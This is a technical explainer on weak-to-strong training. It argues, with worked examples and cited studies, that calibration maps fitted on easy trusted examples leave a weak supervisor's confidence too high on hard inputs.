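# Why a weak supervisor's confidence, calibrated on easy examples, fails on hard ones

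## How a weak model's confidence is corrected with trusted labels

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model (the strong model) on labels produced by a less capable one (the weak supervisor). Researchers study it mainly because they expect that people will later have to supervise systems that outperform them. The weak supervisor gets some labels wrong, so whoever trains the strong model wants to know how far to rely on each label. Most models provide a confidence for each label, which is the probability they assign to that label being correct. This confidence tends to be inaccurate, so people usually correct it by comparing it with the truth on a small set of trusted examples, whose labels somebody has checked.

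Take a small model that answers 10,000 questions, each with two possible answers. People check 500 of the answers, and since they can only check what they can work out for themselves, all 500 belong to easy questions. Among these, the answers with a confidence of 0.8 turn out to be right nine times in ten. So the checkers raise 0.8 to 0.9, and they do so across all 10,000 questions. Now suppose that 2,000 answers in the full set have a raw confidence of 0.8, half of them on easy questions and half on hard ones, and that on the hard ones the model is right only six times in ten. The corrected confidence predicts 1,800 right answers among the 2,000. The true number is 1,500. The raw confidence predicted 1,600, so the correction tripled the error, although every label behind it was true. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

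### The weak-to-strong set-up

The standard form of the experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They worry that a future system might write a million lines of complicated code and that no human reviewer could reliably tell whether it is safe to run. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so they use a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

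They first fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. This model then labels examples it has not seen, and they fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

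If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model trained on weak labels reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. Burns and colleagues found a PGR of about 0.5 on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

For each of their 22 yes-or-no language tasks, Burns and colleagues split the dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used its class probabilities on the other half as labels. These labels are soft, so the strong model learns from "yes with probability 0.8" rather than from the hard label "yes". According to the survey *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), soft labels can produce better classifiers than hard ones, but skewed confidence values can harm the result.

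Later work has kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same three steps and the same measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model again represents humans and the strong one represents much-smarter-than-human models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in that study's technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that they used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including one that trains only on labels the weak supervisor is confident about, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of AI agents then reached 0.97. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure, the gain was within the noise, so any figure from a single small pair of models calls for caution.

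Burns and colleagues name two places where the analogy with human supervision is loose. Future models may be much better at imitating human errors than today's large models are at imitating small models' errors. Today's large models were also pretrained on plenty of human-level work, so their abilities may be unusually easy to bring out.

Another difference may matter more for confidence. Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were "typically well-calibrated", but their supervisor had learned from true labels on one half of a dataset before labeling the other half. People who can check only the easy questions have no true labels for the hard ones to learn from.

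### Measuring whether confidence is right

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of being correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where Ŷ is the model's label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 labels with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A finite sample cannot settle whether the condition holds exactly, because confidence can take any value and few labels share the same one. The common approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n labels into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by the number of labels in it:

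$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a weak supervisor gives five labels with confidence 0.95, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.55, of which three are right. Its average confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus accuracy when that is positive, is 0.05. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the upper bin (0.95 against 0.80) and 0.05 in the lower one (0.55 against 0.60). Each bin holds half the labels, so the ECE is 0.10. The overconfidence figure is smaller because the supervisor's confidence is too high in the upper bin and too low in the lower one, and these errors partly cancel in a plain average.

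Two other measures score each label separately. Let c be 1 when a label is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and let p be the confidence:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[c_i \ln p_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

For the ten labels, the Brier score is 0.213 and the log loss is 0.659. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the one wrong label at 0.95 contributes −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which is almost half of the 6.6 total summed over the ten labels.

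Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that such a score is a sum of several parts, only one of which is calibration error. A supervisor that gave 0.70 to all ten labels would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the bad ones. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence that the confidence can be used to sort labels.

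### The calibration maps

A calibration map is a function, fitted on trusted examples, that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. It leaves the model itself untouched. The simplest in common use is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a number for each possible answer, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number T before that conversion:

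$$q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Correcting 0.8 to 0.9 in the opening case requires a T of 0.63. Changing T never changes the label, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest. So when there are two possible answers, temperature scaling can lower confidence towards 0.5 but never below it, even if the supervisor is wrong more often than right on some kind of question.

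Platt scaling has a second parameter. It takes the log-odds of the confidence, z = ln(p/(1−p)), and fits a slope a and an intercept b:

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For two answers, temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of assuming a formula like this. It chooses the steps that minimize squared error, with the constraint that the function never decreases as raw confidence rises.

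Fitting the first two maps to the ten labels by log loss gives the following.

| Labels | Share correct | Raw confidence | Temperature scaling (T = 2.08) | Platt scaling (a = 0.36, b = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling nearly corrects the upper group's confidence but makes the lower group's slightly worse, because a single T moves all confidences either towards 0.5 or away from it. The log loss still improves, from 0.659 to 0.593. Platt scaling matches both groups exactly, but this is weak evidence for the method because it has two parameters and only two groups to match.

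On real data the simple map works well, at least when the trusted examples resemble the rest. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and held back 5,000 images to fit the correction. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on the test images from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. A much more flexible variant, with about ten thousand parameters, overfitted the held-back images and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Because trusted labels are scarce in weak-to-strong training, this risk of overfitting is a good reason to use maps with one or two parameters.

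### The procedure

Put together, the method has five steps.

1. Collect trusted examples. People label a small set of inputs, and everyone downstream treats those labels as correct.
2. Score them. The weak supervisor labels the same inputs, which it must not have trained on. Each input now has a raw confidence and a mark for right or wrong.
3. Fit the map. An optimizer finds the T, or the a and b, with the lowest log loss on the trusted examples. For T alone this takes a fraction of a second.
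4. Apply the map to the pool. The weak supervisor labels the large set of unlabeled inputs, and the map converts each raw confidence into a corrected one.
5. Train the strong model on the pool, letting the corrected confidence decide how much each weak label counts, whether as a soft label, as a weight or as a cut-off.

No published experiment seems to run all five steps and report the results by difficulty, though parts of the procedure have existed for years. *Learning to Learn from Weak Supervision by Full Supervision* (2017) describes a network that learns from a small human-labeled set how reliable weak labels are. Its scores then scale the training updates of a second network. *Named Entity Recognition with Small Strongly Labeled and Large Weakly Labeled Data* (2021) uses a cruder method for the task of finding names in text. It groups predictions by score, measures each group's accuracy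 on a validation set, and uses that accuracy as the confidence for new predictions in the group.

The closest recent method is in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which trains a small network to estimate, from the weak supervisor's internal activations, whether a label is correct. This estimate replaces the raw confidence instead of correcting it, but it also depends on labeled examples from elsewhere. For mathematics, the network was fitted on MATH, a set of competition problems with plentiful labels, and applied to the harder OMNI-MATH. Its ECE there was 0.11, and 69% of the labels it selected were correct. On general-knowledge questions, where it was also fitted on one question set and applied to others, its ECE was 0.03 and 98% of the selected labels were correct. The two cases also differ in subject and weak supervisor, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap.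 The mathematics students still got about 90% of the improvement that true labels would have given. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the scores only to pick the top-ranked labels, and for that the order of the scores matters more than their exact values.

### The assumption underneath

Fitting the map in step 3 estimates how often a label with raw confidence s is correct among the trusted examples. Using it in step 4 requires the same to hold in the pool:

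$$P_{\text{pool}}(\text{correct} \mid s) = P_{\text{trusted}}(\text{correct} \mid s)$$

for every s that occurs there. Guo and colleagues assume something stronger, namely that the training, validation and test sets all come from one distribution. The weaker condition would be enough. The pool may contain more low-confidence labels than the trusted set does, and no harm follows as long as a 0.6 is right equally often in both (and the trusted set has enough such labels to fit on).

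*Local Calibration* (2021) classes temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression as global methods, each of which learns one transformation from old confidence to new. Because the transformation uses only the confidence score, an easy question and a hard question that both score 0.8 get the same corrected value. If the weak supervisor is right less often on the hard question, as is common, no temperature T can fit both.

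The routine check, computing the ECE on held-out trusted examples, won't catch the error either, because those examples are also easy questions. In the opening case, another 500 of them would only confirm that the weak model is right 90% of the time on easy questions when its confidence is 0.8.

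## Choosing the trusted examples, and what "easy" means

Trusted examples tend to be easy because the people who collect them want correct labels. Hard questions take longer to label, and even experts get many of them wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that PhD holders and PhD students make errors on up to 40% of problems in specialized areas of physics. Anyone with a fixed budget for checking therefore gets more reliable labels from easy questions. Public datasets also tend to have more easy questions than hard ones. The science and mathematics questions that Hase and colleagues took from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, include 1,143 at high-school level and 603 at college level.

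Quality control usually adds to the imbalance. A common rule is to have several people label each question and keep only the questions on which they agree. Take a pool that is half easy and half hard, with two possible answers per question, and suppose that an annotator is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 65% of the time on the hard half. Three annotators working independently will all agree on 86% of the easy questions but only 32% of the hard ones, so the surviving set is 73% easy. The rule does serve its purpose. A single annotator would have mislabeled 20% of the pool, while only 3.7% of the surviving labels are wrong. But almost all of those errors are on hard questions, where 13.5% of the surviving labels are wrong. If an expert then reviews the set and drops whatever she cannot settle, the share of hard questions shrinks again. (These numbers are invented too, and real annotators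 often make the same mistakes as each other, which lets more wrong labels through.)

All of this selects questions that are human-easy, meaning easy for people to label correctly. But the calibration map is fitted to the weak supervisor's answers, so it depends on whether the questions are model-easy, meaning easy for the weak supervisor to label correctly. People often use "easy" for both, though the two are only loosely related.

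### The case for easy examples

There are good arguments for using easy examples on purpose, at least as training data, although earlier experiments had pointed the other way. BERT, a language model from 2018, did worse on common-sense questions after fine-tuning on easy examples than after fine-tuning on hard ones. Hase and colleagues made the same comparison with much larger models, mainly Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

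They used four sets of questions: ARC (school science), the MMLU questions mentioned above, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8k (arithmetic word problems). In their main experiments they put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, either all easy or all hard, and tested the model on hard questions only. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

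$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions with easy examples, hard examples or no examples. An SGR of 1 means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. The table gives one result for each set of questions, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | Number of hard questions | SGR |
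|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU | high school | college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Hase and colleagues summarize this as recovering 70% to 100% of the gap. The result for ARC is solid. For StrategyQA, the interval runs from below 0% to above 160%, so the data barely narrow down how much of the gap was recovered.

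When hard labels were assumed to cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a given budget on easy labels led to better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On the MMLU questions, easy examples also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The benefit weakened when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

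Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether a model that has learned to judge solutions to easy problems can also judge solutions to hard ones. They used the MATH competition problems, which come in five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained reward models on only the easy problems, then applied them to problems of all levels. A reward model scores a solution for correctness, and in the main version it scores each step.

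One use of the reward model was to re-rank solutions. A second model writes many solutions to the same problem, and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on harder problems. On programming tasks, a reward model trained on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs. With this selection, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of the interview-level tasks, compared with 6.0% when it wrote a single program in its default way.

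The other use of the scores was as rewards in reinforcement learning. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 19.8% to 29.4% on the test problems, while reinforcement learning with the true final answers to problems at every difficulty level reached only 25.6%. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4%. On hard problems it rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, about seven more correct answers out of some 260.

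*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a little recent support. Small models trained on planning problems of limited size also improved on larger ones, most of all when trained with reinforcement learning.

All of these studies measure accuracy or ranking, and none includes calibration among its main results. Good accuracy does not imply good calibration. Suppose a model that has seen easy examples answers 60% of hard questions correctly, the same share as a model that has seen hard ones. Its SGR is 1 whether its average confidence on those questions is 0.60 or 0.85.

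Re-ranking is even less sensitive to calibration, because it only compares solutions to the same problem. If a reward model gives every solution to a hard problem double the score it should, the same answer still wins the vote. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, scores determine how much labels on different questions influence the strong model, so scores that are too high on hard questions give those labels too much weight.

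Easy examples may well be good for training but bad for calibration. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples get a pretrained model to use knowledge it already has, on questions of any difficulty. That is plausible, because giving the correct answer is the same task on a third-grade question as on a college one. But a calibration map records how often the supervisor is right, which depends on difficulty. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell on harder questions for nearly every measure of hardness they tried.

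### Ten levels of difficulty

These studies mostly used two or three broad difficulty groups, based on human judgments or on features such as the number of reasoning steps. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used ten groups, based on language models' answers. They collected existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran open models on standard benchmarks. The results recorded which questions each of more than 4,300 models answered correctly in six datasets: ARC, GSM8k, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a mix of tasks that had been difficult for language models) and MuSR (puzzles set in long stories).

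They turned the answers into difficulty scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The version they chose, the Rasch model, is the simplest:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 12% when ability is two units lower. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in the same order as counting how many models got each one wrong.

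The difficulty scores seem reliable. When Kordi and colleagues used only a random quarter of the models, they got almost exactly the same order of questions (a rank correlation of at least 0.998). Two newer models whose answers weren't used to compute the scores also did worse on the questions rated harder.

Kordi and colleagues then sorted each dataset into ten bins of equal size, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with the models' results before fine-tuning. The gains were largest on bins close to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model improved on neighboring bins after training on the easiest one, but the gains faded quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, some models did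 worse than before fine-tuning. This happened in both directions. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

The pattern was less clear on some datasets. ARC showed almost no gain on any bin, near or far. On GSM8k, the Qwen models improved moderately even on distant bins, while the Llama models mostly did not improve.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that the earlier work may have overestimated how well training on easy examples generalizes to hard ones. They suspect that groups based on human difficulty overlap heavily in model difficulty, so that a "hard" test set contains many questions that are easy for models. But the studies also differ in method, so it isn't certain that the finer measure of difficulty explains the disagreement. Hase and colleagues mainly put a few examples in the prompt of a model that had no chat training, whereas Kordi and colleagues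 fine-tuned all the parameters of models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions. A few hundred more examples can improve such models less and may harm them more. Both studies found that training helps less when the examples are much easier than the test questions.

### When human and model difficulty differ

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with the usual human measures, and the correlations were weak. The highest they report are 0.56 for answer length in MATH, although a figure caption listing the moderate correlations omits it, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. But the correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08 in MATH, and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. School grade and expert ratings, which seem like better measures of human difficulty than length, also had little relation to model difficulty.

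One of their examples is a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest of the ten bins, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The hardest bin also includes a high-school question about the sample size for an opinion poll, where the calculation gives 1,536.6 and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. The easiest bin includes an eighth-grade question about the harm done by dams and a college question about classifying an enzyme.

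A wrong answer key would also make a simple question look hard for models, and a reader may suspect one in the rolling ball example. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8k they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the hardest bin.

Hase and colleagues found that models get fewer human-hard questions right, even though human and model difficulty are only weakly correlated. Both can be true because a clear difference between averages is compatible with a weak correlation. If a model answers 750 of 1,000 human-easy questions correctly and 600 of 1,000 human-hard ones, its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, yet the correlation between a question being human-hard and the model getting it wrong is only 0.16. The correlation is weak because the model still fails 250 questions that people find easy and correctly answers 600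 that people find hard.

The difference between the two kinds of difficulty determines where a calibration map goes wrong. Suppose, as in the opening case, that among questions the supervisor labels with a raw confidence of 0.8, it is right on 90% of the model-easy ones and 60% of the model-hard ones. But human difficulty is now only a rough guide to model difficulty. Of these questions, 70% of the human-easy ones are model-easy, and 70% of the human-hard ones are model-hard. The trusted examples are all human-easy. The supervisor is right on 81% of them (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6), so the map changes 0.8 to 0.81 on every question. The errors are as follows.

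| | Model-easy (90% right) | Model-hard (60% right) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-easy (the trusted examples) | 0.09 too low | 0.21 too high | correct on average |
| Human-hard | 0.09 too low | 0.21 too high | 0.12 too high |

The confidence is too low in both model-easy cells and too high in both model-hard ones. The rows differ only in their proportions of model-easy and model-hard questions. The errors cancel in the upper row because the map was fitted there, but most questions in the lower row are model-hard, so the confidence there is too high on average. The team could discover the problem in the upper right cell by splitting its trusted examples by model difficulty. It has no labels for the lower row and would have to collect some to see the error there.

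More generally, let h be the share of model-hard questions among the labels with a given raw confidence. The average error across the pool at that confidence is

$$\text{corrected confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (h_{\text{pool}} - h_{\text{trusted}})\,(a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}),$$

where a is the supervisor's accuracy on model-easy and model-hard questions at that confidence. (This assumes that human difficulty makes no further difference once model difficulty is known.) If half of the pool is human-hard, the table's case gives (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.06. The opening case, in which human-easy and model-easy were the same thing, gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, the trusted examples would contain as many model-hard questions as the pool does, and the error would be zero.

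The weak correlations are partly good news for anyone who calibrates on examples that are easy for people. They suggest that these examples include a fair number of questions that are hard for models, and that the average error is smaller than it would be if the same questions were hard for both.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions. Every question in these benchmarks has an answer key, so somebody was able to label it. Weak-to-strong training is meant for questions that people cannot label at all, and nobody has measured the correlation on those questions. It is probably stronger there, because a small model can rarely answer a question that no expert can. The range of human difficulty is also narrow in places, which tends to lower a correlation. Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of the five levels of MATH, and the ARC questions stop at eighth grade. Difficulty averaged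 over thousands of models may also differ from difficulty for a particular weak supervisor.

### Fixing difficulty before scoring the answers

Defining "hard" questions as the ones the supervisor got wrong, and "easy" questions as the ones it got right, makes even a perfectly calibrated supervisor look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose such a supervisor gives 100 labels a confidence of 80% each, and 80 of them are correct. On the 80 easy questions its accuracy is 100%, so it looks underconfident by 20 points. On the 20 hard questions its accuracy is zero, so it looks overconfident by 80 points.

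The result looks just like the hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones). A report of that effect is therefore informative only if difficulty was rated independently of the answers being scored.

The mistake can be less obvious when the supervisor is only one of several models used to rate difficulty. Suppose a researcher calls a question easy if at least two of three models, including the supervisor, answer it correctly. Each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and no question is harder than any other. The supervisor will then be right on 86% of the "easy" questions and 31% of the "hard" ones. If its confidence is always 0.8, it will look underconfident by 6 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 49 on the hard ones. If the researcher rates difficulty using only the other two models, the supervisor's accuracy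 is 80% in both groups and both gaps disappear. Kordi and colleagues used so many models that any one model's answers have almost no influence on the ratings, but a team with only three or four models should leave the supervisor out.

Selection by outcome can also happen while people assemble the trusted set. Suppose the reviewers can see the supervisor's answers and recheck a question whenever the human label disagrees. Of the 100 questions the supervisor answered with confidence 0.8, they find 20 disagreements and drop 10 of those questions as doubtful. The supervisor is now right on 80 of the remaining 90, so a map fitted to them raises the supervisor's confidence from 0.8 to 0.89, although 0.8 was correct. The supervisor becomes overconfident even if the pool is no harder than the trusted set. Reviewers can avoid this by deciding which questions are doubtful before they see the supervisor's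 answers.

The supervisor's own confidence is not a good measure of difficulty either. If "hard" means "low confidence", then all questions with a confidence of 0.8 count as equally hard. This would hide the failure at issue, in which a supervisor gives 0.8 both to questions it gets right 90% of the time and to questions it gets right 60% of the time. Kordi and colleagues also avoid using confidence as a measure, because models often misjudge their own abilities.

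That leaves measures that researchers can fix in advance, such as school grade, the number of reasoning steps, or difficulty scores from other models. The choice of measure affects how much error a study finds. In the table above, a researcher who splits the questions by human difficulty would find 12 points of overconfidence on the hard ones. Splitting the same questions by model difficulty would show 21 points of overconfidence on the hard ones and also 9 points of underconfidence on the easy ones.

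## Why a map fitted on easy examples gives too much confidence on hard ones

Suppose a team has fixed a measure of difficulty that divides the inputs into those that are easy and those that are hard for the weak supervisor. Let $a_E(s)$ be the share of correct labels among easy inputs with raw confidence s, and let $a_H(s)$ be the same share among hard inputs. Suppose also that every trusted example is easy, that there are plenty of them, and that the calibration map is flexible enough to fit them perfectly. The map then turns s into $a_E(s)$. But a label on a hard input with the same raw confidence is correct only with probability $a_H(s)$, so the overconfidence there is

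$$a_E(s) - a_H(s).$$

The number of trusted examples does not appear in this expression, so adding easy examples does not reduce the map's overconfidence on hard ones. It only makes the estimate of $a_E$ more precise. If 95% of the easy labels at some score are correct, the standard error of that estimate is 1.5 percentage points with 200 trusted examples at that score and 0.15 points with 20,000. If only 65% of the hard labels at that score are correct, the map is about 30 points too confident on them in both cases.

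Adding unlabeled hard inputs doesn't solve the problem either, unless the team assumes something about them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with a very small case in which all the hard inputs look alike and have the same score. In one possible world 25% of their labels are correct, and in another 75% are. The easy examples and the unlabeled hard inputs are identical in both worlds, so any procedure must output the same confidence in both, and that confidence is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

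### A correction that does harm

Suppose a weak supervisor gives a raw confidence of 0.90 to a set of questions with two possible answers, and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones (these numbers are invented). The log-odds of 0.90 are ln 9, or about 2.20, and those of 0.95 are about 2.94. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, so fitting on the easy questions gives T = 2.20/2.94 ≈ 0.75. The log-odds of 0.65 are about 0.62, so the hard questions need T ≈ 3.55. The temperature fitted on easy questions therefore raises the supervisor's confidence on hard ones from 0.90 to 0.95, when it should fall to 0.65.

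| | Confidence | Overconfidence on hard inputs | Log loss on hard inputs | Log loss on easy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| T = 0.75, fitted on easy examples | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| T = 3.55, fitted on hard examples | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On the hard inputs, the correction widens the gap from 25 to 30 points and raises the log loss from 0.87 to 1.08, when the best possible value is 0.65. It lowers the log loss by about 0.017 on easy inputs but raises it by about 0.207 on hard ones, twelve times as much. The correction therefore raises the average log loss of the whole pool when more than about 7.5% of the inputs are hard.

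The correction does harm here because the supervisor was underconfident on the easy inputs. If it had been overconfident on them, T would have been above 1, and the correction would have lowered its confidence on the hard inputs, but probably not by enough. Language models that answer mathematics questions seem to fit this second case.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They used GSM8K and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers in the problems. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens (the pieces of text it writes one at a time) of its final answer. For two models, they fitted maps on GSM8K and applied them unchanged to GSMHard. The table gives the ECE on GSMHard.

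| Model and map | Raw | Fitted on GSM8K | Fitted on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, temperature scaling | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, isotonic regression | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B, temperature scaling | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-4B, isotonic regression | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |

The easy examples helped in all four cases, but they achieved only 15% to 38% of the reduction that hard examples did. Lack of data can't explain the difference, because GSM8K supplied 7,473 examples for the fit and GSMHard only 919. This is not a test of weak-to-strong training, because nobody trained a second model on the answers. GSMHard is also hard in one particular way, so the result may not hold for other kinds of difficulty.

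A transferred correction is more likely to do harm when the raw confidence was already good. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. They fitted maps for these judges on one kind of task, such as trivia or programming, and applied them to another. Among eight small judges with poor raw confidence, Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of the transfers, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Among four larger judges with better raw confidence, Platt scaling made the score worse in 55%. The tasks differed in much more than difficulty, and each map was fitted on only 24 examples, so these rates are a rough guide at best.

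### Three parts of the error

So far the map has fitted the easy inputs perfectly. A real map g is only an approximation, and a real trusted set is usually a filtered selection of easy inputs. Write $a_K(s)$ for the share of correct labels among the easy inputs that survive the filter. The overconfidence on hard inputs then splits into three parts:

$$g(s) - a_H(s) = \underbrace{g(s)-a_K(s)}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{a_K(s)-a_E(s)}_{\text{filtering}} + \underbrace{a_E(s)-a_H(s)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

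Better maps and more easy data reduce the misfit, at least at scores that the trusted examples cover. An unfiltered sample of easy inputs removes the filtering term, but the difficulty term remains even after all of these changes.

### The same score means less on a hard input

A supervisor's raw confidence usually falls on hard inputs, but often by less than its accuracy does. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the GSM8K questions correctly and 35% of the GSMHard ones. If it was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, the ECE figures imply that its average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

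Bayes' rule shows what an insensitive score leads to. Let $A_H$ be the supervisor's overall accuracy on hard inputs. At a given score, the odds that a hard label is correct are

$$\frac{a_H(s)}{1-a_H(s)} = \frac{P_H(s \mid \text{correct})}{P_H(s \mid \text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{A_H}{1-A_H}$$

and the same holds for easy inputs with E in place of H. The first factor measures how strongly the score points to a correct label. Suppose that it is the same for both groups, and that the supervisor is right on 90% of the easy inputs and 60% of the hard ones. The overall odds are then 9 and 1.5, so at every score a hard label has one-sixth of the odds of an easy one. Where 95% of the easy labels are correct (odds of 19), only 76% of the hard ones are (odds of about 3.2). The scores separate correct labels from wrong ones equally well in both groups, and still no single map can suit them both.

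This is closely related to an explanation of the hard-easy effect in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as something that may be no more than regression to the mean, which occurs because confidence is only noisily related to accuracy. A noisy score reflects only part of what makes an input hard, so among inputs with the same score, accuracy is lower on the harder ones.

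The same reasoning predicts which parameter of Platt scaling should change. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) derives the Platt formula by assuming that the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance. Applied to correct and wrong labels, with z as the log-odds of the raw confidence, the derivation gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid z)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid z)} = \underbrace{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}}_{a}\,z \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{A}{1-A}}_{b},$$

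where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean values of z for correct and wrong labels, σ² is their common variance and A is the overall accuracy. If harder inputs change only the accuracy, the slope a stays the same and the intercept b falls by the change in the log-odds of A.

Ma and colleagues report Platt fits that allow a rough check. These fits use another confidence measure, p(True). To produce it, the model reads its own answer and gives a probability that the answer is true rather than false.

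| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSMHard | Slope, GSM8K → GSMHard | Intercept, GSM8K → GSMHard | Change in intercept | Change predicted from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 35.0% | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.48 → −1.74 | −2.22 | −2.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 25.8% | 0.65 → 0.79 | 1.07 → −1.36 | −2.43 | −2.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 32.0% | 0.054 → 0.065 | 0.46 → −1.29 | −1.75 | −1.37 |
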